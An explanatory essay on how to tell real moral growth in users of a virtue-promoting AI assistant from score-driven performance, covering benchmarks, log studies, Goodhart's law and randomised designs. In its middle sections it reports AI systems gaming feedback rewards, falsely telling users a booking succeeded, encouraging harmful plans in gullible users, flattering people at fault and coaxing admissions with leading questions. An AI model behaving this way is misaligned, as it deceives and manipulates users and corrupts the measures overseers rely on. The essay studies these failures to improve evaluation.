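# How to tell real moral growth in users of an AI assistant from behaviour put on for the measure

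## What virtue-promoting assistants aim at and how they are evaluated today

A virtue-promoting assistant is an AI system designed to help its users become better people, for example more honest or more patient. Like most AI assistants, it would usually be a chatbot built on a large language model, a program that has learned to write replies from very large amounts of text. It succeeds only if the user changes in a way that carries over into their dealings with other people after the conversation ends, whereas an ordinary assistant only has to produce the email or summary the user wanted.

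It is hard to measure whether a virtue-promoting assistant succeeds. Its developer can easily count how often users write honest or patient things in the chat, but that count can rise either because users have become more honest or for reasons that have little to do with their character. Telling these cases apart requires defining the change in question and knowing what evaluators of AI assistants currently record.

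### The proposal

Louis Tay, Karina Vold and Ashton Anderson (2025) set out the aim of virtue-promoting assistants in a short commentary in *Psychological Sciences researcher*. They write that current AI "helps us perform apologies, but it does not help us become more considerate ...". In their example, a user who forgot a friend's birthday asks a chatbot how to apologise. The chatbot produces a polished apology within seconds, but does not ask why the user forgot or what it would take to rebuild trust.

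Tay, Vold and Anderson would prefer a reply that still helps draft the apology, but also reminds the user that a true apology acknowledges the harm, expresses remorse and offers to make amends, and asks how the user feels about what happened. They treat other virtues in the same way. If a student wants a summary, the assistant provides one and suggests reading the key sections in full. If someone is preparing for a difficult conversation, it asks whether they are seeking to be understood or to understand. Tay, Vold and Anderson see an obstacle in how chatbots are trained. Developers often tune a model on human feedback, which pushes it towards replies that match what the user already believes, but an assistant meant to improve character would sometimes have to challenge its users.

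The commentary contains no data on whether the slower reply changes anyone, and it might not. A user who has to say how she feels before she gets her draft can type two sentences of remorse she doesn't feel and then send the draft, performing for both the assistant and the friend.

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), a paper with contributors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, argues that AI systems should actively support human flourishing, but on the users' own terms. It contrasts consented guidance, in which a person authorises a system to help bring immediate actions into line with higher-order goals, with an arrangement in which someone else defines or enforces those goals. On this view, an acceptable assistant is one that a user picks because he already wants to be more patient. His consent helps to justify the guidance ethically,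 but it doesn't make real growth easier to measure, since a person who wants to be patient usually also wants to look patient, not least to himself.

### What would count as moral growth

In Book II, chapter 4 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes doing a virtuous act from acting virtuously. He has argued that people become just by doing just acts, which raises the question of how they can do just acts before they are just. He answers that a person can do the right act without having the virtue, as someone can produce a grammatical sentence by chance, or because another person supplied it, without knowing grammar. To act virtuously, he holds, a person must know what he is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and unchanging character.

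Copying out a chatbot's apology is very similar to the grammar case. The words are right, but the chatbot supplied them, so we can't infer from them what the user would have said by herself, or whether she would have apologised at all if it had taken more than a few seconds.

Modern accounts put more weight on the pattern of a person's conduct than on any one act. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition of character and virtue from Tyler VanderWeele, who directs the Human Flourishing Program at Harvard. The definition includes "acting to promote good in all circumstances", a standard few people would meet. The personality psychologist William Fleeson has a less demanding account, in which a trait is the distribution of a person's behaviour over many occasions. An honest person may sometimes act dishonestly, but she acts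 honestly on most occasions. Growth is then a shift of the whole distribution, so a single admission of fault or a single good month is weak evidence of it.

Moral growth here means a lasting change in a person's disposition to act well, for fitting reasons, across situations and when unobserved. "Fitting reasons" covers Aristotle's requirements that the agent know what he is doing and choose the act for its own sake. "Lasting" corresponds to his requirement of a firm character, although the change need not be permanent. A stable pattern would have to hold across situations and when no one is watching. Performance for the measure is behaviour or speech that a person puts on because it is being scored, and that raises the score without any lasting change in the person.

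A person's reasons are the hardest part of this definition to assess. Observers can see whether conduct lasts and whether it spreads to new situations, but they can only infer reasons from the circumstances in which the person does or does not act well. This limitation matters for the most serious objection to the distinction between real growth and behaviour put on for the measure.

### The objection from habit

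The objection to contrasting moral growth with performance is that virtue begins as performance. Aristotle says that people become just by doing just acts, as they learn to build by building. A child who apologises because a parent is standing behind her does not choose the apology for its own sake and has no firm character yet, but nobody calls her a fraud. Her parents regard the forced apology as practice and expect her to apologise unprompted in time. Similarly, a user who admits a mistake because the assistant keeps count may be on the way to admitting mistakes without the count. Performance and growth would then be two stages of one process, and an evaluator who treats them as opposites would misunderstand how people learn.

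This is a convincing account of learning, but it does not show that the score measures real growth. Suppose a child has been apologising while a parent watches. If she still apologises after the parent leaves, the practice worked. If she stops, she had learned to apologise only when watched. The two cases look the same while the parent is present, so no amount of data from that period can tell them apart. Testing for growth in an assistant's user therefore means looking at what he does when he has no reason to perform, either after the scoring has stopped or in situations it never covered.

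The test of persistence can mislead in both directions. A user who stops owning up may have left the practice too early, so his failure shows that he had not grown by then but not that he never could. Someone who continues may have found a new reason to perform, such as a spouse's approval, or picked up a reflex. A person who apologises to everyone for everything would pass the test, but Aristotle would still deny him the virtue because his apologies do not depend on knowing what he did wrong. Evaluators therefore have to remove more than one reason to perform and check that the behaviour occurs when it is called for and not otherwise.

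All of this requires evidence about users. Current evaluations supply much more evidence about assistants.

### Scoring the assistant's replies

Laukkonen and colleagues observe that current evaluations are mostly limited to single-turn benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts with a rule for scoring the replies, and "single-turn" means each test is one question and one answer.

The Flourishing AI Benchmark, which Hilliard and colleagues published in July 2025, has 1,229 questions covering seven dimensions of a good life, including character and virtue. Some questions have fixed answers, and others call for advice, such as what to do after accidentally damaging a neighbour's valuable possession. A separate language model scores the advice by answering 25 weighted yes-or-no questions about it, including whether it encourages the development of moral character or virtuous behaviour.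 A yes to that question adds 1 point to a total that can reach 32.5, or about 3 points after rescaling to 100. A reply that tells the user to confess to the neighbour would presumably earn the point. The score does not take into account whether any user follows the advice.

The results suggest that a model can give virtuous-sounding advice, and score well for it, without much grasp of right and wrong. The models scored between 81 and 91 out of 100 on the advice questions about character, but between 6 and 80 on multiple-choice questions about which of two acts is clearly wrong. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, got 85 for its advice and 9 for its moral judgements. Guessing among the four options would have given about 25, so the low score probably also reflects confusion about the format.

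*JaleesBench* (Kadous and Olsen, 2026) comes closer to the right question. It aims to measure what an assistant's counsel does to the person who receives it, which Kadous and Olsen call the residue of the exchange. The idea comes from a hadith, a reported saying of the Prophet Muhammad, that likens a righteous companion to a carrier of perfume whose scent reaches whoever sits nearby. Kadous and Olsen built 140 two-turn dilemmas from a classical Islamic compilation organised by virtue. In each, a simulated user describes the situation and then pushes back, for example with flattery or a complaint that the assistant is judging them. Two judge models score each reply on a five-step scale from −1 for harmful company to +1 for the best counsel.

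But the users in these tests are scripts, and the judges grade the text of the replies. In Kadous and Olsen's results, Ansari, an assistant built for Muslim users, scored +0.48 after the pushback. They then added an instruction to its prompt saying, in effect, that it may change how it speaks under pressure but never what it counsels, and the score rose to +0.84. This is a useful improvement in the assistant, but it cannot be a finding about residue, because no real person received the counsel.

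Tests that use longer conversations are closer to ordinary use. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes over 800 measures of assistant behaviour and 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models. One language model plays a teenage or adult user who pursues a hidden aim over several turns, and another judges whether a given behaviour occurred. This can reveal failures that a single reply would not show. In one conversation, a model first asked for a student's own ideas but ended up supplying a thesis, an outline and a complete essay.

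An assistant that does the user's thinking is a particular problem for promoting virtue, because a person cannot choose an act for its own sake if the assistant chose it for them. *HUMANAGENCYBENCH* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests for this directly. It uses 3,000 user queries generated by language models, 500 for each of six ways of supporting a person's agency, defined as the capacity to shape one's own future through action. The 20 assistants tested averaged 38.7% for leaving important decisions to the user and 30.5% for encouraging learning. MIT Media Lab also reports its weakest results in learning and skill development.

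The judge model behind these figures agrees only partly with people. Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people assess a sample of the replies, and compared the model's scores with the average human score. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement was 0.583 overall. It was lowest, at 0.290, for encouraging learning, which is arguably the closest of the six things they measured to helping a person grow.

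Most of these researchers acknowledge that their evaluations leave out users. Hilliard and colleagues say that finding out whether a model's advice helps people flourish would take a longitudinal study, one that follows the same people over time. Sturgeon and colleagues expect many effects on agency to be too subtle and slow for a benchmark to capture. MIT Media Lab states that passing a measure of agency support does not by itself show that users become more autonomous. Kadous and Olsen also list limitations, but do not include the absence of users among them.

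Benchmarks are still useful because they can reveal, before anyone uses an assistant, whether it regularly helps people hide their mistakes. But a good score shows only that the coaching looks sound. Users may ignore sound coaching, or it may fail to help them.

### Classifying real conversations

In log studies, researchers sort real users' conversations into categories. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Language models read the conversations so that the researchers could work from summaries and protect users' privacy. The researchers looked for conversations that could harm users by leaving them with false beliefs, value judgements that were not authentically theirs, or actions out of line with their values. A company that wanted to count honest or patient remarks would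 use the same method.

The study also shows that a transcript reveals little about a user's life. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because users' values and later actions seldom appear in the chat. Privacy restrictions confined them to one transcript at a time, so they could not follow a person across conversations. Users occasionally returned and reported what had happened. Some regretted sending messages that the assistant had drafted, using phrases like "it wasn't me". Such signs that a person had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018% of conversations. The researchers regard their estimates of actual harm as a likely lower bound, since people who regret something may never tell the chatbot.

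Good conduct is at least as likely to go unreported. A man who has admitted to his brother that he was wrong has no particular reason to tell the assistant. The logs may not show his improvement at all, while they record every admirable sentiment that other users type and never act on.

Sharma and colleagues give a reason to distrust users' own judgments of whether an assistant helped them. In a separate set of conversations on which users had given feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. In the main sample, the rate of such potential was highest, at about 8%, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Most of a virtue-promoting assistant's work would take place in conversations of this kind, so approval is a poor measure of growth where a company would be most tempted to use it.

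### Following the users

Fewer studies follow users, and most of those have measured something other than moral growth. Laukkonen and colleagues call for longitudinal research that combines users' reports with researchers' observations to find out whether an assistant supports growth or creates dependence. They propose adding autonomy, mastery of skills and resilience to the measures of mood, loneliness and emotional satisfaction used in the studies they cite. Because long studies are hard to run, they also suggest short-term markers that might predict long-term results.

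These researchers are right to call for tracking users over time, and they count virtue as part of flourishing. But the outcomes they propose to track measure little about how a user treats other people. A user could become more autonomous, skilled and resilient over a year and still lie to his colleagues as often as before.

A project led by Tay, funded by a $3.5 million grant from the John Templeton Foundation, comes closer to what the definition of moral growth requires. In the abstract published by the foundation, the applicants write that people already use conversational agents for counselling and coaching on limited evidence, which they blame on short studies and a narrow focus on short-term subjective well-being. They suspect that agents trained to please will do little for character and may even foster what they call moral atrophy. They plan to design agents around character virtues,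 with advice from experts in several disciplines, and then test them in experiments and longitudinal studies that include behavioural assessments, such as phone use and videos.

The abstract describes a plan, with one sentence still beginning "If funded", and reports no findings. The plan does include recording behaviour, which is more than a benchmark or a satisfaction survey offers. How much the records reveal will depend on the virtue. Phone use could plausibly provide some evidence of patience or self-control, but it is harder to see how it would provide evidence of honesty.

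### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a company offers an assistant that coaches people to own up to their mistakes. Users tell it about their conflicts at home and at work, and software marks each conflict in which the user admits fault to the assistant. The share of conflicts in which users admit fault rises from 40% at the start to 60% after three months of use.

That share is an in-product score, a measure of the user's virtue computed from activity inside the assistant, such as conversations or check-ins. The company wants to announce that its users have become more honest about their failings. Its evidence is a rise of 20 percentage points in the score, and the coaching may well have scored well on every benchmark described above.

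Three of the invented users each missed a deadline and let a colleague take the blame. Ruth tells the assistant that it was her fault, and the next morning she tells the colleague and their manager. Daniel tells the assistant the same thing in much the same words but tells no one else. Ruth and Daniel get the same score. Ines, who has changed more than either of them, went straight to the colleague and never mentioned the matter to the assistant, so her conflict is not scored.

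Growth could therefore account for all of the 20-point rise or none of it, and some growth might not show up in the figure. To tell how much of the rise is growth, the company would need to find out how many of the extra admissions users also make to the person they wronged, and whether they still do so when the coaching is over and nobody is counting.

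## How a score can rise without moral growth

In the invented example, the share of conflicts in which users admit fault to the assistant rose from 40% to 60%. That could happen without anyone becoming more honest. Users may have learned what the software counts, the assistant may have learned to draw out admissions, or the company may have reported only the figures that came out well.

The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) explain that under this law, a proxy measure stops being useful once it becomes a goal in itself. A proxy is something easy to measure that stands in for something hard to measure, as admissions typed to an assistant stand in for honesty about one's failings. In the 1970s, the American psychologist Donald Campbell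 similarly argued that the more a social statistic such as a test score is used to make decisions, the more pressure people are under to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor.

Campbell's law adds to Goodhart's the worry that rewarding a score can harm the behaviour it is meant to measure. Daniel, the invented user who confesses only to the assistant, makes the score less informative. If being scored also leads him to think that confessing to software settles the matter, he may own up to his colleagues less than he did before.

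### Users who learn what counts

People tend to describe themselves in ways that others will approve of, which psychologists call social desirability bias. A person describing a quarrel has some reason to look good even if nobody is scoring them. An assistant that coaches people to admit fault also makes it obvious what earns approval. After a few weeks, a user of the invented assistant might notice that "I should have told her sooner" ends the conversation warmly, while "she should have asked" leads to another question. He may then begin with the first sentence. This need not be cynical, since people pick up the expected way of talking in most new settings.

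Streaks and badges give users another reason to adapt. Suppose the company awards a badge for frequent admissions. One user has been reporting ten conflicts a month and admitting fault in four of them. To earn the badge, she starts reporting five small lapses as well, such as leaving the milk out, and admits fault in all five. She now admits fault in nine conflicts out of fifteen, which raises her score from 40% to 60%, the company's full 20 points, although she handles the ten serious conflicts as she did before.

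A demand effect is a change in answers or behaviour caused by participants guessing what the researchers hope to find. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) estimated how large these effects can be by leading some participants to believe the researchers wanted a higher response and others a lower one. On their assumptions, the response people would give without this pressure lies between the two groups' average responses, which serve as bounds. Across 11 classic tasks the bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations, a shift that would move someone from the middle of a group to about the 55th percentile. De Quidt and colleagues conclude that typical demand effects are probably modest.

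This is somewhat reassuring for the invented company, because if each conflict counts as a separate yes-or-no answer, 0.13 standard deviations comes to about 6 percentage points, well short of 20. But the average may not apply to its users. The 2017 working paper reports seven experiments with around 19,000 participants, and sensitivity to demand varied with the task, the pool of participants and how attentive they were. The tasks were also laboratory games, in which participants normally have to guess what the researchers are looking for, whereas users of a moral coach have heard for three months what behaviour it encourages. People may also change their conduct simply because someone is watching, an effect that researchers have measured separately.

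### Improvement that lowers a self-rating

The company might try to check its score by surveying users on how readily they admit mistakes, but users' ratings of themselves can fall even when they have improved. People's social surroundings influence their survey answers by supplying the standard they judge themselves by, an effect called reference bias. A user who has begun to notice her own evasions may rate herself 5 out of 7 where she used to choose 6, even though she now admits mistakes more often.

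The best-known evidence comes from *Promise and Paradox* (West and colleagues, 2016), which asked American eighth-graders to rate their own conscientiousness, self-control and grit. Among the 1,368 pupils described in the 2015 version of the paper, those who rated themselves higher also tended to have better attendance, better behaviour and larger gains in test scores, so the ratings seemed to measure something real. Yet pupils at over-subscribed charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, rated themselves lower than pupils at ordinary district schools. Some of these charter schools admit pupils by lottery, which let the researchers separate the school's effect from differences in who applies. Attending a charter school raised achievement and attendance but lowered the self-ratings.

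The schools may really have weakened the children's self-control, or children in stricter schools may have judged themselves by a stricter standard. Education Next's *The Limitations of Self-Report Measures of Non-Cognitive Skills* argues that the second explanation is more plausible, though West and colleagues call their own evidence for it suggestive. The study compared children in different schools, whereas the company would compare each user with her earlier self, so we can only infer from it that one person's standard rises as she improves. That inference seems reasonable here, because the coaching is supposed to make people notice faults they used to overlook.

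The questionnaire score would then have fallen while the in-product score rose. The company would be tempted to drop the questionnaire, even if scores on it fell because the coaching worked.

### An assistant trained on the score

The score can also rise because developers train the assistant on it. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out many replies, a reward function gives each one a number, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the reward function gives high numbers to replies that are followed by an admission of fault, training will favour whatever wording tends to come before admissions. That might be good coaching, or it might be a leading question such as "Part of this was on you, wasn't it?", which many people will say yes to because they want to end the conversation. Both can earn the same reward, because the reward function has no information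 about what the user later says to the colleague.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took small language models that already had safety training and trained them further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error the user could not see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, and the model learned to tell them the booking had gone through.

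In another setting, users brought personal problems to the model as they might to a therapist. The researchers made only 2% of these users gullible enough to reward the model for encouraging harmful plans, such as taking drugs. The model learned to encourage those users and gave appropriate advice to almost everyone else. A check on the model's average conduct could easily miss this. Standard benchmarks for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the model before and after this training.

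Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training did little, even when they made up three quarters of the data. Using a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data often helped. But in the booking task, after filtering, the model stopped falsely claiming success and learned instead to steer users away from booking at all. A company that filtered out its assistant's leading questions might likewise find that the assistant had learned a behaviour that was harder to spot.

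These experiments used only simulated users, and the researchers designed some of them to be pleased by harmful replies. The results show what behaviour training can produce if such users exist, but not how common they are.

Researchers at Meta have since tried a similar kind of training on the public. Users of Meta's chatbot can mark a reply with a heart, which the company calls a Love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart. They then trained two new versions of the chatbot, using these predictions as part of the reward, along with helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned users to the old version or one of the new ones, and each version received at least a million prompts. The version whose training gave the most weight to hearts received 28% more of them than the old one,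 a rise from about 0.10% of replies to about 0.13%.

Part of the gain in hearts may have come from the model saying "bye" more often. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. "Bye" appeared in 0.72% of the old version's replies and 2.8% of those from the version trained hardest on hearts. That version sometimes said goodbye several turns in a row to a user who was still typing, and its helpfulness score fell by 16%. A milder version gained 9.7% more hearts, and its helpfulness score fell by 4%. "Bye" appeared in 2.0% of its replies, but Han and colleagues did not see the repeated goodbyes.

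Anyone reading Meta's transcripts could see what had gone wrong, because a chatbot that says goodbye to someone who has just arrived is plainly broken. The invented company would find its problem harder to spot, since an admission that a user typed to please the assistant looks the same in a transcript as one he meant.

Competition between companies may make matters worse. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% increase in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even when the models were instructed to stay truthful. The audiences were simulated here too, but the result is a reason to doubt that an instruction such as "do not put words in the user's mouth" would be enough.

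### Flattery and making amends

Companies usually care about whether users like the product and come back, which rewards something other than moral growth. Sycophancy is the tendency of chatbots to agree with, flatter or validate their users excessively. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) reports how sycophancy affects people who may be at fault in a conflict, the same situation that the invented assistant handles.

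Across 11 leading models, chatbots endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

Three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States then tested the effects. In the first two, 804 and 801 people imagined themselves as the person at fault in one of four disputes and read a reply that either endorsed their actions or agreed with the crowd that they were wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a model that the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or not. Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been and how willing they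 were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour.

In the live conversations, people who had talked to the sycophantic model were about 10% less willing to make amends than those who had talked to the other model, or about half a point on a seven-point scale. They were also about 25% more convinced they were in the right. In the two experiments with imagined disputes, willingness to make amends was 28% and 21% lower. Yet participants in the live conversations trusted the sycophantic model more, rated its replies as better and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. Whether participants in the second experiment were told that the reply came from a human or an AI made no significant difference to how much it swayed their judgment.

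It is less clear how much of this effect is harm done by flattery. The experiments had no neutral condition, because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap could therefore come from disapproving replies making people more willing to apologise, rather than sycophantic replies making them less willing. The main outcome was also what people said they were willing to do, minutes after the AI had judged their conduct, so some may have given the answer they thought was expected. Cheng and colleagues also examined letters that participants wrote to the other person, and found an apology or admission of fault in 75% of those written after a non-sycophantic reply and 50% of those written after a sycophantic one. Writing a letter is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, but this analysis was exploratory, and it is much easier to write a letter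 for a study than to hand one to a colleague.

The finding about trust gives more reason to doubt that users will notice when an assistant leads them astray. It fits with an experiment described in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), in which Sabour and colleagues gave AI advisers a hidden objective. Participants' odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. Developers cannot simply rely on another model to notice the problem either. Sharma and colleagues, who found higher approval for potentially disempowering Claude conversations, also tested a preference model, which predicts the replies people would prefer and supplies a reward in training. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but it sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher.

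An assistant rewarded for both admissions and return visits could coax an admission out of a user and then flatter them for making it. Flattery before the admission could lower the invented company's score, since people who feel they are in the right have nothing to admit. Praise afterwards, such as "That took courage, and you've done the hard part", would make the chat more pleasant and the talk with the colleague seem less necessary. This is conjecture, but if it happened, the in-product score and user satisfaction would both rise while fewer people made amends.

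### What the company chooses to count

The company decides which outcome to report. In their account of the Meta project, Han and colleagues write that choosing a signal often starts with "vibes", which they later check. They chose hearts partly because hearts predicted whether users would stay. An increase of 10 percentage points in the share of hearts a user gave on the first day went with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. Retention is a sensible test for a company that wants people to keep using its chatbot, but it would be a strange one for a virtue-promoting assistant, because a user who has learned to own up may need the assistant less.

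The choice of users can matter just as much. Suppose that half of the invented assistant's users admit fault in 60% of their conflicts and the other half in 20%. If both halves report equally many conflicts, the average is 40%. People who dislike admitting fault are probably more likely to tire of an assistant that keeps asking them to. If everyone in the 20% group leaves before the third month, the company's average rises 20 points to 60%, even though no user has changed. This loss of participants before the outcome is measured is called attrition.

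If the score drifts between 40% and 60% from month to month, the company can show a rise by starting its chart in a low month and ending it in a high one. It can also test many versions of the assistant and announce the one that happened to do best.

All of this can happen without anyone lying. A company has no data on people who have left, and it may have a good reason to exclude the first month, when the software was still full of bugs. But it usually makes these choices after seeing the numbers, and it has far more reason to question a choice that makes the product look bad than one that makes it look good.

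### Dividing effort between reflection and rehearsal

The company also decides how the score works, and so what users gain by gaming it. Kleinberg and Raghavan, computer scientists at Cornell University, have a mathematical model of this decision. In their model, a person has a limited budget of effort to divide among several activities. The evaluator cannot see the effort. It sees only certain features, such as test results, and the value of each feature is

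F = f(α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …)

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the amounts of effort spent on each activity, each α is how much a unit of that effort contributes to the feature, and f rises with effort, though it may do so at a diminishing rate. The evaluator combines the features into a score, and the person divides her effort so as to make the score as high as possible.

In their example, a student can study, cheat on the test or copy the homework. An hour of study adds 2 units to the test and 2 to the homework, while an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test alone and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework alone. Cheating and copying each raise one mark faster than study does, but matching an hour of study on both marks would take 40 minutes of each, or 80 minutes in total. A teacher who weights the two marks correctly can therefore make studying the student's best choice. If cheating and copying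 added 5 units an hour instead of 3, matching an hour of study would take only 48 minutes, and no grading scheme could make studying the best choice for a student who cared only about her grade.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that an evaluator can induce the effort it wants unless people can replace it with less effort of another kind without lowering any of the features. If any reasonable scoring rule can induce the desired effort, a simple weighted sum of the features can too.

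The same reasoning applies to the invented assistant. Suppose the company adds an outside measure, based on what users do away from the product, and users can spend an hour in one of two ways. Reflecting on their conflicts adds 2 points to the in-product score and 2 to the outside measure. Rehearsing phrases that the software recognises adds 5 points to the in-product score and nothing to the outside measure. The company gives the outside measure a weight of w, between 0 and 1, and the in-product score a weight of 1 − w.

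An hour of reflection is then worth 2(1 − w) + 2w, which is always 2. An hour of rehearsal is worth 5(1 − w). Reflection is worth more only if 2 > 5(1 − w), or w > 0.6.

| Weight on the outside measure | Value of an hour of reflection | Value of an hour of rehearsal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 1 |

A company that counts only what happens in the product sets w to 0 and rewards rehearsal two and a half times as much as reflection. Giving the two measures equal weight still favours rehearsal.

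The outside measure is also useful to the company only if it is slow to game. Suppose it is a friend's rating, and an hour spent flattering the friend adds 4 points to it and nothing to the in-product score. That hour is worth 4w, so reflection beats flattery only if w is below 0.5. But reflection beats rehearsal only if w is above 0.6, so no weight makes reflection beat both. If flattery added 3 points instead, any weight between 0.6 and about 0.67 would work.

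Kleinberg and Raghavan doubt that keeping the weights secret would work for long, because people can infer much about a rule from its results, and insiders would know more than everyone else. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the model to people who do not fully know the rule, and who put in effort to pass a threshold rather than to keep raising their score. Badges set such a threshold. If the invented company gave a badge for 10 in-product points, a user could rehearse for two hours, collect it and stop.

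The model's most important limitation is the assumption that users care only about the score. A man who downloads the assistant because he keeps lying to his wife may well spend his hour reflecting even if rehearsal earns more points. Another user may never look at the score, in which case no weight will affect what she does. The company can therefore use the threshold of 0.6 to tell whether the points favour reflection or rehearsal, but not to predict how many users will respond to them, or whether someone who reflects for the points would carry on without them.

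## Randomised comparison with people who do not get the assistant

The invented company knows that its in-product score rose by 20 points in three months, but not how the same people would have behaved without the assistant. People often look for a coach when things are going badly, perhaps after a quarrel they regret, and some of them would have behaved better three months later anyway. To estimate how much people would have improved without the assistant, the company can pick a holdout group at random to go without it or get it later.

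### How a holdout works

Suppose 1,000 people ask to join. The company randomly chooses 500 to get the assistant and puts the other 500 on a waiting list. Because the choice is random, the two groups should start out much alike in honesty, age, how bad their last quarrel was, and things the company never thought to measure. After three months, the company asks everyone about their latest conflict and whether they admitted their share of the fault to the other person. If clearly more people in the assistant group say they did, and about as many people answer in each group, the company can attribute the difference to offering the assistant.

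People on the waiting list have no conversations with the assistant to score, so a company with a plain holdout cannot use its in-product score to compare the two groups. It needs evidence of what people do outside the product.

Some of the 500 will never open the assistant, so the company compares everyone it offered the assistant with everyone it did not, whether or not they used it. Statisticians call this an intention-to-treat analysis. Leaving out the non-users could bias the result. Suppose 300 people use the assistant and 200 do not, and the users were already more willing to admit fault. Without the assistant, 50% of the 300 and 30% of the 200 would have admitted fault, which is 42% of the whole group. The waiting list contains the same mixture, so 42% of people there admit fault too. Comparing only the 300 users with the waiting list would then show a gap of 8 points even if the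 assistant did nothing.

An analysis by assignment understates what the assistant does for the people who use it. If 45% of the group with the assistant admit fault, against 42% of the waiting list, the offer made a difference of 3 points. But only 60% of the group took it up, so the company can correct for uptake:

effect on users = difference between the groups ÷ difference in uptake = 3 ÷ 0.6 = 5 points

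If some people on the waiting list had got the assistant through a friend, the company would subtract their share of the list from the 60%. The correction also assumes that the offer has no effect on people who never use the assistant. That may be wrong here, because an invitation to admit your mistakes could prompt someone to think about one without opening the app, which would make the 5-point estimate too high.

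Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested Flourish, a well-being app with a chatbot, mood check-ins, suggested activities, badges and streaks. They randomly assigned 486 students at three American institutions to use the app for six weeks or to wait, and analysed every student in the group they were assigned to. By the sixth week, the students with the app reported more positive feelings than those who waited, by about a third of a standard deviation. They also gained more in belonging and resilience over the trial. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly.

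Two of the researchers work for the app's developer and a third advises it and holds shares, although researchers without such ties led recruitment and data collection. A bigger problem is that students rated their own well-being and knew whether they had the app. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out demand effects, but point out that 58% of participants spontaneously described better well-being when asked what using the app was like. However, a student who wanted to please the researchers in a questionnaire would probably want to do so in a comment too.

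### Placebo assistants

A placebo assistant looks like the real one and takes as much time to use, but leaves out the moral coaching. The invented company could build one that asks users to describe their conflicts and records them in a diary, without commenting on who was at fault. The software can score these conversations too, so the company can compare the two groups both inside and outside the product.

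In the invented example, placebo users admit fault in 40% of their conflicts at the start and 46% after three months. That 6-point rise cannot be due to coaching. It may come from a quieter time of year, from users getting used to describing quarrels to a machine, or from the departure of users who disliked the questions. The rate among coached users rises by 20 points, which leaves 14 points to attribute to the coaching.

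The more closely a placebo resembles the real thing, the more alternative explanations it rules out. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who chatted with Replika, a companion chatbot, with people who played word games such as Wordle. Researchers have also compared the meditation app Headspace with Lumosity, a set of brain-training games. Games give the comparison group a task but nothing to talk to, so if the Replika users changed more, any chatbot might have had the same effect.

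Schöne, Salecha and colleagues came closer in *Structured AI Dialogues Can Increase Happiness and Meaning in Life* by giving the comparison group a chatbot too. They tested four chatbots on 2,922 people. One asked users to savour good experiences, another to express gratitude, a third to reflect on what gave their lives meaning, and the last to retell their lives as a hero's journey. All four improved short-term well-being more than the control chatbot did, so chatting with an AI cannot by itself explain the gains. But people who have just discussed what makes their lives meaningful can easily guess why they are then asked about meaning.

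In a 28-day study with OpenAI, described in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked 981 people to talk to an AI for five minutes a day about personal matters, impersonal ones, or whatever they liked. Everyone used the AI, and only the topic differed. People came to prefer AI to humans for discussing personal issues only when their conversations turned personal. This is good evidence that five minutes a day with a chatbot was not enough alone to produce the shift. The invented company could use the same design by having its assistant talk to half its users about an impersonal topic such as cooking.

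A placebo can also be too similar to the assistant being tested. *MEM-STRESS* (2026) tested a stress-management chatbot that draws on a memory of each user's patterns. The control chatbot used only the current conversation, but both recommended exercises from dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment that teaches people to manage strong emotions. Comparing the two can therefore show what the memory adds, but not whether the exercises help. If the invented company's placebo asked "What might you have done differently?", it would be doing some of the coaching itself, and the 14 points would understate the assistant's effect.

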